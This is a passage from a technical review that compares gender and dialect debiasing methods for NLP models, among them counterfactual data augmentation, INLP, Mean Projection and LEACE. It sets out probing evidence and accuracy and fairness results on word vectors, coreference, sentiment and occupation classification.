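In the causal view, whether debiasing costs accuracy also depends on the data used for testing. Anthis and Veitch prove that if the misleading association came from selection, the best invariant classifier is the most accurate classifier on data without that association. If selection depended on the label, each label must also make up the same share of both datasets. The two-feature example fits this case if women and men are actually equally likely to be nurses and the 80% agreement comes from how someone collected the biographies. On data without the association, the untreated classifier drops from 88.4% to 74.9%, while the one trained with CDA stays at 84.1%. Removing the overall difference gives 80.0%, and CDA with the missed proxy gives 81.2%.

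If most nurses are women wherever the classifier will be used, the 4.3-point drop in accuracy from CDA is a real loss, and the theorem does not imply any offsetting gain. Someone then has to decide whether equal treatment justifies the extra errors.

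## Probing studies of what changes inside the model

Researchers probe a trained network's vectors before and after debiasing to see how either method changes them. The first such tests were on word vectors.

### What projection leaves in word vectors

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined Bolukbasi and colleagues' word vectors before and after hard debiasing, which sets every gender-neutral word's component along the gender direction to zero. They took the 500 words that leaned most towards "he" in the original vectors and the 500 that leaned most towards "she", leaving out words such as "mother" that refer to gender by definition. A clustering algorithm sorted the 1,000 words into two groups without being given the gender labels. The groups matched the "he" and "she" words with 99.9% accuracy for the original vectors and 92.5% for the debiased vectors.

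Hard debiasing changes how neutral words relate to "he" and "she" but barely changes how they relate to each other. Suppose the vectors for "nurse" and "receptionist" have length 1, gender components of 0.3 and 0.2, and a similarity of 0.60. Gender contributes only 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.06 of that similarity. Removing the gender components and rescaling both vectors to length 1 lowers it to 0.58. "Nurse" is now equally close to "he" and "she" but still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

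Gonen and Goldberg also measured a word's bias by the share of its nearest neighbours that originally leaned male or female. Across a list of professions, the correlation between this share and the profession's original bias was 0.747 before debiasing and 0.606 after it. They then trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 98.3% with the original vectors and 88.9% with the debiased ones. They warn that a résumé classifier could likewise learn a preference from some male-associated words and extend it to others.

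Ravfogel and colleagues repeated these tests after 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe, another set of fixed word vectors.

| Test | Before INLP | After INLP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear classifier for gender, accuracy | 100% | 49.3% |
| Small neural network for gender, accuracy | not reported | 85.0% |
| Overlap between clusters and gender | 100% | 0.31% |
| Correlation of original bias with neighbours' bias | 0.852 | 0.734 |

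The overlap score is zero when the clusters are unrelated to gender, so it is not on the same scale as the 92.5% above, where guessing would give 50%. Still, INLP clearly broke up the two large clusters that hard debiasing had left in place.

The neighbour measure fell much less, and it probably could not fall to zero without damaging the vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that "chemist" can still count as male-biased simply because it is close to other scientific words, which leaned male in the original vectors. Moving "chemist" away from those words would also remove the information that chemistry is a science.

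The neural network reached 85.0%, but a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel, the type of classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance on the same vectors. If the team had tried only that probe, gender would have seemed to be gone from them.

### Collateral damage

INLP needs many more rounds than Mean Projection, and Haghighatkhah and colleagues checked how the extra rounds affected the rest of the vectors. Among the three nearest neighbours of each of 40 random words, 120 in all, Mean Projection changed 8 and INLP changed 43. For 22 given names, Mean Projection changed 24 of the 66 neighbours and INLP changed 56. More than half of the new neighbours after Mean Projection were other given names, while most of those after INLP were not normally spelled names.

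INLP seemed to do better than Mean Projection on SimLex-999, which tests the quality of word vectors by comparing their similarities with human ratings. INLP raised the correlation from 0.373 to 0.489, while Mean Projection raised it only to 0.385 (0.373 in the paper's summary table). But most of INLP's gain came between rounds 8 and 14, when a linear classifier could hardly detect gender any more. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore replaced the later rounds with projections along random directions, which were more likely to be chosen if the data varied more along them. The random rows in the table are averages over 500 runs.

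| Treatment | SimLex-999 correlation |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.373 |
| INLP, 35 rounds | 0.489 |
| INLP, 8 rounds, then 27 random projections | 0.486 |
| Mean Projection, then 34 random projections | 0.478 |
| 35 random projections | 0.447 |

Random projections alone produced almost two thirds of the gain. The improvement therefore comes mostly from having fewer dimensions and not from removing gender.

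The results were similar on the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures whether male names are closer than female names to words for careers, mathematics or science, with zero as the ideal score. On the careers test, the score was 0.173 after Mean Projection and 0.008 after INLP, but adding random projections after Mean Projection brought the average down to INLP's level. Random projections alone made most scores slightly worse, so removing some gender information was necessary. The later rounds of INLP don't seem to have removed any more of it, since a small neural network could still predict gender with 81.6% accuracy after Mean Projection and 85.0% after INLP.

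Amnesic probing removes a property from a model to find out whether the model uses it, so removing other information along with the property is a particular problem. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech version of this experiment on BERT, erasing the property at one layer at a time and measuring how well the model still predicted missing words. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. INLP removed 360 dimensions, nearly half of each vector, so its result is weaker evidence about part of speech than that of LEACE, which removed 17. Linear probes detect part of speech best in earlier layers, so the layer where a property is easiest to detect is not necessarily the one where removing it does the most harm.

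Belrose and colleagues tested erasing part of speech at every layer in LLaMA-7B and six other language models. The table gives the losses for all seven in bits per byte, where lower is better. SAL is the method with orthogonal projections. The last column gives the loss from predicting text using only the frequency of each token (a word or piece of a word).

| Model | Untreated | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Frequencies only |
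| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing random directions did almost no harm, so Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on part of speech. They add that SAL on its own would have overstated this reliance. LEACE may overstate it too. After LEACE, three of the four Pythia models predicted text worse than token frequencies alone would, and a model that had lost only part of speech should do at least as well as those frequencies. Some of the damage probably occurs because the later layers receive vectors unlike any they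 processed in training. Part of speech matters for predicting nearly every word, so erasing gender should harm prediction much less.

### Why a probe can delete task information

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that part of the damage comes from the probe. INLP uses gender classifiers to identify the gender features. Kumar et al. prove that such a classifier can also put weight on task features, even when the gender features predict gender perfectly and are in separate coordinates from the task features.

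In a small example, each of four people has a vector (m, g), where m is +1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons, and g is positive for women and negative for men.

| Person | Original | After one round | After two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Male surgeon | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Female surgeon | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Male nurse | (1, −3) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) |

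The sign of g gives everyone's gender, so a classifier doesn't need m. But a support vector machine finds the boundary farthest from the nearest points. If it uses only g, the nearest points are at a distance of 1. If it weights m and g equally, all four points are at a distance of √2, or about 1.41. It therefore uses equal weights, although this doesn't make it more accurate.

Projecting out that direction damages m. Suppose the final classifier used only m, and so was always right without using gender. After one round of INLP, it gives the female nurse and the male surgeon the same score, 0. The remaining direction still separates some women from some men, so the second round removes it too, along with all information about the job.

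Gender and job are uncorrelated in this example. The problem comes from the two points nearest the boundary, a female nurse and a male surgeon, who both fit the stereotype. Mean Projection would remove only g, because the average woman is at (0, 2) and the average man is at (0, −2). If most nurses were women, it would also damage m. Training the probe on one occupation at a time, as Ravfogel and colleagues did for biographies, solves the problem here because the two nurses differ only in g.

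Kumar and colleagues tested the argument on trained networks. They trained each classifier only on texts with the same value of the unwanted property, so it had no reason to use that property. They then froze each classifier and applied INLP to its vectors. Ideally, this should not have changed the predictions.

In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words such as "fifteen", and the unwanted property was sentence length. INLP eventually reduced its accuracy to 50%, the level of guessing, and did so faster when length and label were more strongly correlated. In tests of RoBERTa on real data, removing information about negation from a natural language inference model reduced it to guessing whenever negation was correlated with the label. On two sets of tweets, removing information about gender or race (as estimated from dialect) lowered accuracy below 60% whenever the property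 was correlated with the task.

Stopping INLP when task accuracy starts to drop does not solve the problem. In the artificial task, when length and label agreed in 80% of examples, accuracy began to drop after about seven rounds. At that point, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it did before INLP. The projection had mixed length into the features the classifier relied on.

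These results also weaken the conclusions of amnesic probing, because the classifiers lost accuracy even though they had not used the property that INLP removed. But Kumar and colleagues' main experiments are harsher than ordinary debiasing, because they keep the final classifier frozen, while Ravfogel and colleagues retrain it after the projection.

Kumar and colleagues suggest counterfactual data augmentation as an alternative. The two texts in a good pair differ only in the unwanted property, so training on both doesn't push the model to discard task features. They add that the method works less well when the pairs miss some aspects of the property.

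### Probing models trained on swapped text

*How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023) compared CDA with two methods that act on a model's vectors, SentenceDebias and Context-debias. Context-debias retrains a model so that its vectors for stereotyped words are at right angles to those for gender words. For CDA, the study used Webster and colleagues' versions of BERT-large and ALBERT-large, whose pre-training included swapped text.

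Their probe learned to tell explicitly female words such as "she" from male ones such as "he". They then applied it to words such as "nurse" and "engineer" in sentences without any gender words. If the probe labels "nurse" as female, the vector still carries the stereotype. The table gives the results for BERT-large, along with two common measures of bias. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) is a version of WEAT for models such as BERT, and the log probability bias score (LPBS) compares the probabilities of "he" and "she" in sentences such as "_ is a doctor". The ideal is 50% for the probe's accuracy and zero for the other measures.

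| Treatment | Probe accuracy | Probe confidence (0 to 0.5) | SEAT effect size | LPBS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78% | 0.20 | 1.675 | 1.301 |
| CDA | 75% | 0.16 | 1.148 | 0.409 |
| SentenceDebias | 76% | 0.02 | 1.675 | 0.514 |
| Context-debias | 62% | 0.16 | 0.260 | 1.650 |

CDA reduced LPBS by more than two thirds but barely changed the probe's accuracy. In ALBERT-large, it lowered the probe's accuracy much more, from 83% to 63%. A probe with no information about gender might score nearly as high, since the paper's list has 30 male stereotypes and only 21 female ones. Always answering "male" would score 59% if every word counted equally.

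SentenceDebias almost eliminated the probe's confidence without making it much less accurate. The gender differences in the vectors became very small but mostly kept their signs, so a later classifier could recover them by using larger weights.

Context-debias removed most of the bias measured by SEAT but increased the bias measured by LPBS. SentenceDebias removed most of the bias measured by LPBS but none of the bias measured by SEAT. Tokpo and colleagues explain part of this difference by noting that SentenceDebias edits the model's final vectors, which directly changes the probabilities of gender words but leaves the associations in earlier layers unchanged.

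A probe's accuracy also doesn't show how easy the information was to find. One probe might need 100 examples and another 100,000 to reach the same accuracy. More recent studies therefore measure compression. Imagine sending a list of n people's genders to someone who already has their vectors. Without a probe, this takes one bit per person. With a probe, the sender splits the list into blocks and sends the first block, of n₁ people, in full. A probe trained on the blocks sent so far then predicts the next one, and better predictions mean that fewer bits are needed:

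compression = n / (n₁ − Σ log₂ pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks assigns to the true genders in the next block. A compression of 4 means each person's gender takes a quarter of a bit to encode on average. A compression near 1 means the probe barely shortens the encoding.

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov used this measure on RoBERTa models fine-tuned for coreference resolution, the task of deciding which expressions refer to the same person. They masked the pronouns and tested whether a probe could predict a profession's stereotypical gender from the profession word's vector. They measured bias as the difference in F1, a score out of 100, between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that reverse it.

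| Model | Compression | F1 difference | F1 difference after retraining the final classifier on the original data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 0.96 | n/a | n/a |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.98 | 6.63 | 6.07 |
| Fine-tuning with CDA | 1.50 | 2.30 | 3.67 |

The probe could hardly detect the stereotype before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning made it detectable, and CDA prevented about half of that increase in detectability. Retraining only the final classifier on the original data brought back some of the bias, but it stayed well below that of the ordinarily fine-tuned model. With CDA, F1 on ordinary coreference data rose slightly, from 76.4 to 77.2.

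The stage at which CDA is applied also matters. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) used a score called compression to measure how easily a probe could read a person's gender from each layer's representation of their biography. In every model they tested, gender was easiest to read in the final layer, where projection usually acts. Using CDA during pre-training lowered compression from 23.08 to 11.98, while applying it to a finished model made little difference.

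The two versions of CDA had almost the same gender neutrality score on the DiFair benchmark, where the ideal is 100. BERT-large scored 58.7 without treatment, 84.3 with CDA during pre-training and 84.6 with CDA afterwards. Even the better version left gender very easy to read from inside the model. Its compression of 11.98 means that encoding each person's gender takes only 0.08 bits, compared with 0.04 before CDA.

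It is less clear whether fine-tuning restores what CDA removed during pre-training. Tokpo and colleagues ran their probe only before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, they measured the models' decisions and found that none of the three methods had significantly reduced the TPR gap on its own. Fine-tuning may have restored the bias, or the methods may never have removed the information that the task relied on. Webster and colleagues found that some of the benefit survived fine-tuning on sentence similarity, which suggests that the answer depends on the task.

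Fine-tuning without any debiasing can also change how easily a probe detects gender. When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations from biographies, compression fell from 10.12 to 4.12, meaning gender became harder to detect. A probe result from before fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to the finished classifier.

### Readable gender and fair decisions

Orgad and colleagues' occupation experiments show how far probe results and decisions can diverge. They did not test CDA on this task, but they balanced the training data so that each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, as CDA also does. They trained one model on data balanced by dropping examples, another on data balanced by repeating them, and a third on biographies without names and gender words. They measured bias as the correlation between an occupation's TPR gap and its share of women, where zero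 is best.

| Training data | Compression | Correlation | Correlation after retraining the final classifier on the original data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Names and gender words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Balanced by dropping examples | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Balanced by repeating examples | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Removing gender words made gender by far the hardest for a probe to detect, but the classifier's errors correlated with the stereotype almost as strongly as before. Dropping examples left gender about as easy to detect as in the original model, but cut that correlation by more than half. Someone who chose whichever of these two models had the lower probe score would have picked the one with the higher correlation.

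In another experiment, the team left RoBERTa's vectors unchanged and trained only a final classifier on them. Training that classifier on balanced data lowered the correlation from 0.84 to 0.16 and raised accuracy from 82.4% to 83.1%, on test data with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. Gender remained exactly as readable from the vectors, with a compression of 10.12, but the classifier used it much less.

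A model can get a high probe score without having learned anything about gender. A RoBERTa with random weights had a compression of 5.61 on the biographies, higher than the fine-tuned model's 4.12. Words such as "she" affect the vectors of any network that processes them, including an untrained one.

Probe scores help predict how biased a model could become if someone retrains its final classifier. Across the occupation models, compression accounted for only 5% of the variation in the total TPR gap before retraining, but 45% after retraining on the original data. Gender information that a probe can read is therefore a risk in an encoder that other people will reuse. Measuring a finished classifier's decisions is still the only way to know whether they are fair.

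## Task experiments on coreference, occupation and sentiment

Several experiments from 2018 to 2024 measured both the accuracy and the bias of a finished model. They used models far smaller than current ones, so the trade-off between accuracy and bias is more informative than the exact scores. The accuracy loss ranged from nothing measurable to 17 percentage points, and it was largest where the protected attribute strongly predicts the label.

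### Pronouns and occupations

In 2018 two teams independently compared gender swapping with the best-known projection method of the time, Bolukbasi and colleagues' hard debiasing of word vectors. Both teams trained coreference resolution models on the same collection of texts and measured accuracy with F1, which accounts for both missed and false links.

Lu and colleagues tested for bias with sentences such as "The doctor ran because he was late". A coreference system scores how likely "doctor" and "he" are to refer to the same person, and the score should not change if "she" replaces "he". For each occupation, the team averaged the change over 20 such sentences. The bias score is the average size of that change across occupations.

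The first system they tested keeps its word vectors fixed during training.

| Treatment | F1 | Bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.2 | 3.00 |
| Debiased word vectors | 67.1 | 2.03 |
| CDA | 67.4 | 1.03 |
| Both | 67.1 | 0.51 |

No treatment changed F1 by more than 0.2. CDA removed 66% of the bias, debiased vectors removed 32%, and the two together removed 83%. However, the bias test favours CDA because it swaps the same pronouns that CDA swaps in the training texts.

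The second system adjusts its word vectors during training, so the team could debias them before training, after, or both. In the last column, a positive number means the system links occupations more readily to "he" on average.

| Treatment | F1 | Bias | Bias with direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69.1 | 2.95 | +2.74 |
| Vectors debiased before training | 68.8 | 2.50 | +2.24 |
| Vectors debiased after training | 66.0 | 0.90 | +0.14 |
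| Vectors debiased both times | 66.5 | 1.38 | −0.54 |
| CDA | 69.0 | 0.93 | +0.07 |
| CDA, vectors debiased before training | 68.5 | 0.72 | +0.39 |
| CDA, vectors debiased after training | 66.1 | 2.03 | −2.03 |
| CDA, vectors debiased both times | 65.9 | 2.89 | −2.89 |

Debiasing the word vectors before training barely reduced bias, because training put it back. Lu and colleagues infer this because debiasing them again after training had an effect, and it would have had none if the vectors had stayed unbiased. Debiasing after training removed much more bias but lowered F1 by about three points, because the rest of the network had adapted to the old vectors. In a language model that learned its own vectors, the same step raised perplexity from 83 to 1,128, which makes the model useless. Ravfogel and colleagues' later procedure limits this kind of damage by retraining the final classifier after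 the projection.

CDA followed by debiasing after training overcorrected. In the last row, the bias is almost as large as it was without treatment, but in the opposite direction. The two bias columns also have the same magnitude there, which can only happen if practically every occupation now goes more readily with "she". CDA had probably balanced the network's responses to "he" and "she" for the vectors used in training, and changing those vectors afterwards upset the balance.

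The other team, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), built a harder test called WinoBias in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution: Evaluation and Debiasing Methods*. It has 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations, and they come in two types. The first type requires knowledge of the world, and an example might read "The lawyer hired the assistant because he had too many cases". The pronoun refers to the lawyer, and still does if "she" replaces "he", but a system that relies on stereotypes may then choose the assistant, because most assistants are women. In the second type, grammar settles the answer, as in "The lawyer met the assistant and then thanked her for the help". The bias score is the difference in F1 between sentences whose right answer fits the stereotype and those whose right answer reverses it.

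Over 80% of the people referred to as "he" or "she" in the training texts are male, and mentions of men are more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title. To swap genders, Zhao and colleagues first replaced every name with a code such as E1, so that they didn't have to find a counterpart of the other gender for each name. They then asked crowd workers to rewrite phrases for the other gender and extracted swapping rules from the results. The table shows the results on the development data for the same neural system that Lu and colleagues used in their first experiment.

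| Treatment | F1 on ordinary text | Bias, world knowledge | Bias, grammar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.7 | 26.6 | 13.5 |
| Names replaced | 66.4 | 21.3 | 16.1 |
| Names replaced, debiased vectors | 66.5 | 7.9 | 0.9 |
| Names replaced, swapped copies added | 66.2 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| All three | 66.3 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

Replacing the names accounts for nearly all of the accuracy loss. After that step, neither swapping nor debiased vectors changed F1 on ordinary text by more than 0.2 points. An older system with hand-designed features gave a similar result. It lost 0.7 points of F1, while its two bias scores fell from 10.6 to 1.9 and from 15.7 to 2.5.

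The bias scores do not show whether the system got better on one kind of sentence or worse on the other. On the separate test data, the neural system's F1 on world-knowledge sentences fell from 74.9 to 62.4 where the answer fits the stereotype and rose from 47.7 to 60.3 where it goes against the stereotype, so the average stayed at 61.3. On the grammar sentences, F1 fell from 88.6 to 78.4 on stereotypical sentences but rose only from 77.3 to 78.0 on the others. The average therefore fell, and the gap narrowed almost entirely because the system got worse on the stereotypical sentences. The average did not fall this way on the development data, and Zhao and colleagues ran the test only once, so the drop may be partly chance.

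Zhao and colleagues also reversed every gender in the ordinary development texts and tested a system that had trained without swapped copies. Its F1 fell only from 66.4 to 65.9. This suggests that ordinary accuracy suffered so little because ordinary texts usually contain enough other clues for a system to find the right answer without the gender clue.

### Dialect and sentiment

In their sentiment experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues varied how strongly a tweet's dialect predicted its label. They raised the share of African-American English among positive tweets from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowered it among negative tweets by the same amount.

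Their classifier consisted of DeepMoji, an encoder that other researchers had trained on millions of tweets to predict emojis, followed by a small network with one hidden layer. INLP removed information about dialect from the hidden layer, and the team then retrained the last layer.

| Share of African-American English in the positive class | Accuracy, untreated | Accuracy, INLP | TPR gap, untreated | TPR gap, INLP |
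| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

At 0.5, where dialect gives no information about sentiment, INLP lowered accuracy by one point and did little to reduce the gap, which was 0.19 without it. That gap cannot come from an association between dialect and sentiment in these training tweets, since there is none. It may come from DeepMoji, which was trained on other tweets and encodes dialect.

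At 0.8, INLP cut the gap by two thirds but lowered accuracy by 17 points. The untreated classifier scored 76% when dialect was no help, so losing dialect as a cue accounts for about 8 of those points. The further fall from 76% to 67% means that INLP also removed information about sentiment. At 0.7, this further fall was about 10 points.

The number of rounds probably explains much of it. Ravfogel and colleagues call the number they used somewhat arbitrary, and for the 0.8 condition they plotted accuracy and the gap after each round. During the first 180 rounds, accuracy hardly fell while the gap shrank a lot. Both dropped further after that. A user could make the same plot on held-out data and stop earlier. However, Kumar and colleagues' experiments on artificial text show that stopping when accuracy starts to fall can leave a model more dependent on the unwanted property than before.

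### Projection on the biographies

Three papers tested projection on Bias in Bios using BERT's vectors, without training BERT itself on the task. All three summarise the TPR gaps across the 28 occupations with the root mean square.

| Experiment | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INLP, Ravfogel and colleagues | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |
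| INLP, Haghighatkhah and colleagues | 74.7% | 74.7% | 0.153 | 0.065 |
| Mean Projection, Haghighatkhah and colleagues | 74.7% | 75.2% | 0.153 | 0.083 |
| LEACE, *LEACE* | 79.3% | 77.3% | 0.198 | 0.084 |
| LEACE with the classifier refitted, *LEACE* | 79.3% | 78.1% | 0.198 | 0.158 |

The untreated accuracies differ by up to six points, although the model and dataset are the same. An accuracy of 75.2% after treatment is therefore a loss of 5.7 points in the first row but a gain of half a point in the third. Comparing only the accuracies after treatment would wrongly suggest that INLP and Mean Projection affect accuracy equally.

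It is hard to say which baseline is more representative. Haghighatkhah and colleagues write that they reproduced the original INLP results almost exactly, yet their untreated classifier scored 6.2 points lower than the original one on what should be the same vectors. A poorly fitted classifier may leave much of the information in the vectors unused, and then a projection can delete some of it at no visible cost. Their comparison of INLP with Mean Projection is still useful, because both started from the same baseline. The two methods were about equally accurate, and INLP left the smaller gap. (A more detailed table in the paper puts the gap after Mean Projection at 0.087 instead of 0.083.)

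Mean Projection here removed up to 28 directions, one for each occupation, calculated from the average representations of women and men in that occupation. INLP ran for 300 rounds. As with the word vectors, removing a few well-chosen directions worked about as well as removing hundreds.

Both teams also tried simpler representations. With FastText, which here represents a biography by the sum or average of fixed word vectors, INLP lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 73.0% and the gap from 0.184 to 0.089 in the original experiment. In the later experiment, Mean Projection had an accuracy of 75.6% and a gap of 0.092, slightly better than INLP's 73.6% and 0.103. With a bag of words, INLP originally raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1%, but in the later experiment accuracy fell slightly, from 77.6% to 77.1%, so the gain does not seem reliable. The paper on Mean Projection also lists a bag-of-words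 gap of 0.001, which is hard to believe because chance differences in the smallest occupations should produce a larger gap even for a perfectly fair classifier.

Each position in a bag-of-words vector corresponds to a word, so Ravfogel and colleagues could see which words the projection affected. They ranked words by how far each moved in the classifier's order of importance. The first four were "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her". But "specializes", "english" and "practices" were also near the top, and these relate more to a person's work than to gender. They may be proxies for gender, or they may be task information that INLP removed by mistake.

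INLP also seems to remove proxies for gender that a word list would miss. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the biographies, but with averaged word vectors the correlation between an occupation's TPR gap and its share of women was still 0.71. With a similar representation, INLP reduced the correlation to 0.425, even though the names and pronouns were still in the text.

### Refitting the classifier after LEACE

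In the last two rows of the table, the 77.3% for LEACE apparently comes from a classifier that Belrose and colleagues fitted to the original vectors and then applied to the edited ones. When they fitted a new classifier to the edited vectors, accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but the gap nearly doubled, undoing about two thirds of the 0.114 reduction LEACE had achieved.

The new classifier can use the gender differences that LEACE leaves within each occupation. In Holstege and colleagues' experiment, too, LEACE narrowed the gap only slightly after they refitted the classifier.

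It is normal to refit a classifier, for example to recover some accuracy, add an occupation or include new data. An organisation that receives the edited vectors from another team has to fit its own classifier because it has no old one. In all of these cases the relevant gap is 0.158, and whoever fits the classifier needs to measure the gap again. A team that keeps its old classifier gets most of the fairness benefit and loses two points of accuracy.

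Refitting also affects the comparison with INLP, whose results already include it. With refitting, LEACE lowered accuracy by 1.2 points and reduced the gap by 0.040, while INLP in the original experiment lowered accuracy by 5.7 points and reduced the gap by 0.089. Part of LEACE's advantage in accuracy therefore comes from removing less of the bias.

### CDA and INLP on the same task

Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023) tested both CDA and INLP on the biographies in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*. They require debiasing to narrow the gap between men's and women's true positive rates without lowering the rate of the group that started with the lower one, such as men in nursing. They argue that the gap can otherwise shrink without benefiting anyone, as when a classifier recognises fewer male surgeons and no more female ones.

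The table shows averages over five runs.

| Measure | Untreated | CDA | INLP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 79.9% | 79.8% | 78.1% |
| RMS TPR gap, in points | 15.7 | 14.2 | 12.1 |
| True positive rate, women | 80.58% | 80.56% | 78.90% |
| True positive rate, men | 78.70% | 78.51% | 76.77% |

Both methods lowered the true positive rate for both groups, though CDA's reductions were negligible. INLP narrowed the gap between the groups more than twice as much as CDA did, but lowered accuracy by nearly two points. That loss is smaller than in the original INLP experiment, where the gap halved and accuracy fell by 5.7 points.

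The results behind the averages differ widely between occupations. CDA widened the gap in 11 of the 28 occupations and INLP in 4. According to the paper's detailed results, CDA met both of Zhu and colleagues' conditions in 14 occupations and INLP in 12. INLP tended to fail in the larger occupations, so it looks worse if those count for more. Among teachers, for instance, it lowered the true positive rate from 45.4% to 40.6% for men and from 59.0% to 51.5% for women.

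The results for surgeons show that a gap can shrink through very different effects. The last row is for a method that enforces Hardt and colleagues' equal opportunity criterion. Zhu and colleagues included this method for comparison.

| Treatment | Male surgeons recognised | Female surgeons recognised | Gap, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.4% | 36.1% | 26.2 |
| CDA | 60.5% | 35.4% | 25.2 |
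| INLP | 58.3% | 42.6% | 15.6 |
| INLP with swapped training data | 61.5% | 43.8% | 17.7 |
| Equal opportunity | 40.2% | 36.9% | 3.3 |

The equal opportunity method produced by far the smallest gap, but it did so by missing more than a third of the male surgeons whom the original classifier had recognised. INLP raised the recognition rate for female surgeons on average, but this improvement is uncertain because the rates for both men and women had a standard deviation of about 9 points across the five runs. The gap between the two rates varied much less, with a standard deviation of half a point.

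Two features of the study make it a weak test of CDA. The team removed common words from the biographies, including "he", "she", "his" and "her", which left CDA little to swap apart from words such as "actress" or "wife". The paper also mentions BERT only in connection with INLP, so the two methods may not have started from the same representation. In Tokpo and Calders' two-class test, by contrast, swapping more than halved the TPR gap.

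For the fourth row of the table, Zhu and colleagues combined the methods by giving INLP swapped as well as original texts. Compared with INLP alone, female surgeons gained about one more point, but the gap was wider. Over all 28 occupations, the gaps listed in the paper have a root mean square of about 12 points with or without the swapped texts, so CDA added almost nothing to INLP in this test. This may again be because so little was left to swap.

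### Swapped texts and reweighting

Chen and colleagues combined CDA with methods that change how much each text counts in training without editing it. They fine-tuned ALBERT and BERT on the biographies and measured two gaps. The group gap is the usual difference in true positive rate (TPR) between real men and real women. The swap gap is the change in TPR when the same biographies are switched from male to female words, so it measures counterfactual consistency.

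In reweighting, an example's weight depends on how rare its combination of gender and occupation is:

weight(g, y) = P(G = g) · P(Y = y) / P(G = g, Y = y)

Suppose half of all biographies are about women but only 14.6% of surgeons' biographies are. A female surgeon's biography then gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.146 = 3.4, and a male surgeon's gets 0.5 / 0.854 = 0.59. With these weights, the two genders count equally among surgeons, as they do in every other occupation weighted the same way. Undersampling reaches a similar balance by dropping examples from the larger group, and oversampling by repeating examples from the smaller one.

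The table gives results for ALBERT, averaged over three runs. Both gaps are root mean squares over occupations, in percentage points.

| Treatment | Accuracy | Group gap | Swap gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95.5% | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| CDA in pre-training only | 95.2% | 8.4 | 2.8 |
| CDA in fine-tuning | 95.5% | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Oversampling | 95.5% | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Undersampling | 94.8% | 5.6 | 0.5 |
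| Reweighting | 95.3% | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| Oversampling and CDA | 95.4% | 5.4 | 0.1 |
| Undersampling and CDA | 94.7% | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| Reweighting and CDA | 95.4% | 4.3 | 0.1 |

CDA during fine-tuning almost eliminated the swap gap without lowering accuracy. Its design nearly guarantees this, since the test swaps the kind of words the model had learned to ignore. The group gap fell by only 0.6 points, less than the variation between runs. CDA during pre-training, in Webster and colleagues' version of ALBERT, did not reduce either gap.

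Reweighting nearly halved the group gap, probably because it also affects proxies. Suppose 10% of women's biographies mention a women's college and no men's biographies do. If 14.6% of surgeons and 90% of nurses are women, the college appears in about 1.5% of surgeons' biographies and 9% of nurses', so it is evidence against "surgeon". CDA leaves those shares unchanged. After reweighting, biographies that mention the college carry 5% of the weight in both occupations, so it no longer helps distinguish them. Reweighting doesn't require anyone to identify the proxy, but like INLP it needs a gender label for every training example.

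Combining reweighting with CDA gave the best overall result, with reweighting's small group gap, CDA's small swap gap, and accuracy within 0.1 points of the untreated model. Undersampling reduced accuracy more because it discards data. Its loss of 0.7 points means about 15% more errors.

Chen and colleagues kept the first sentences. The loss of accuracy may be larger on the usual, harder version of the task, which omits them, because gender is then more useful for prediction. They did not test any projection method, so their results cannot show whether reweighting does better than INLP or LEACE under the same conditions.

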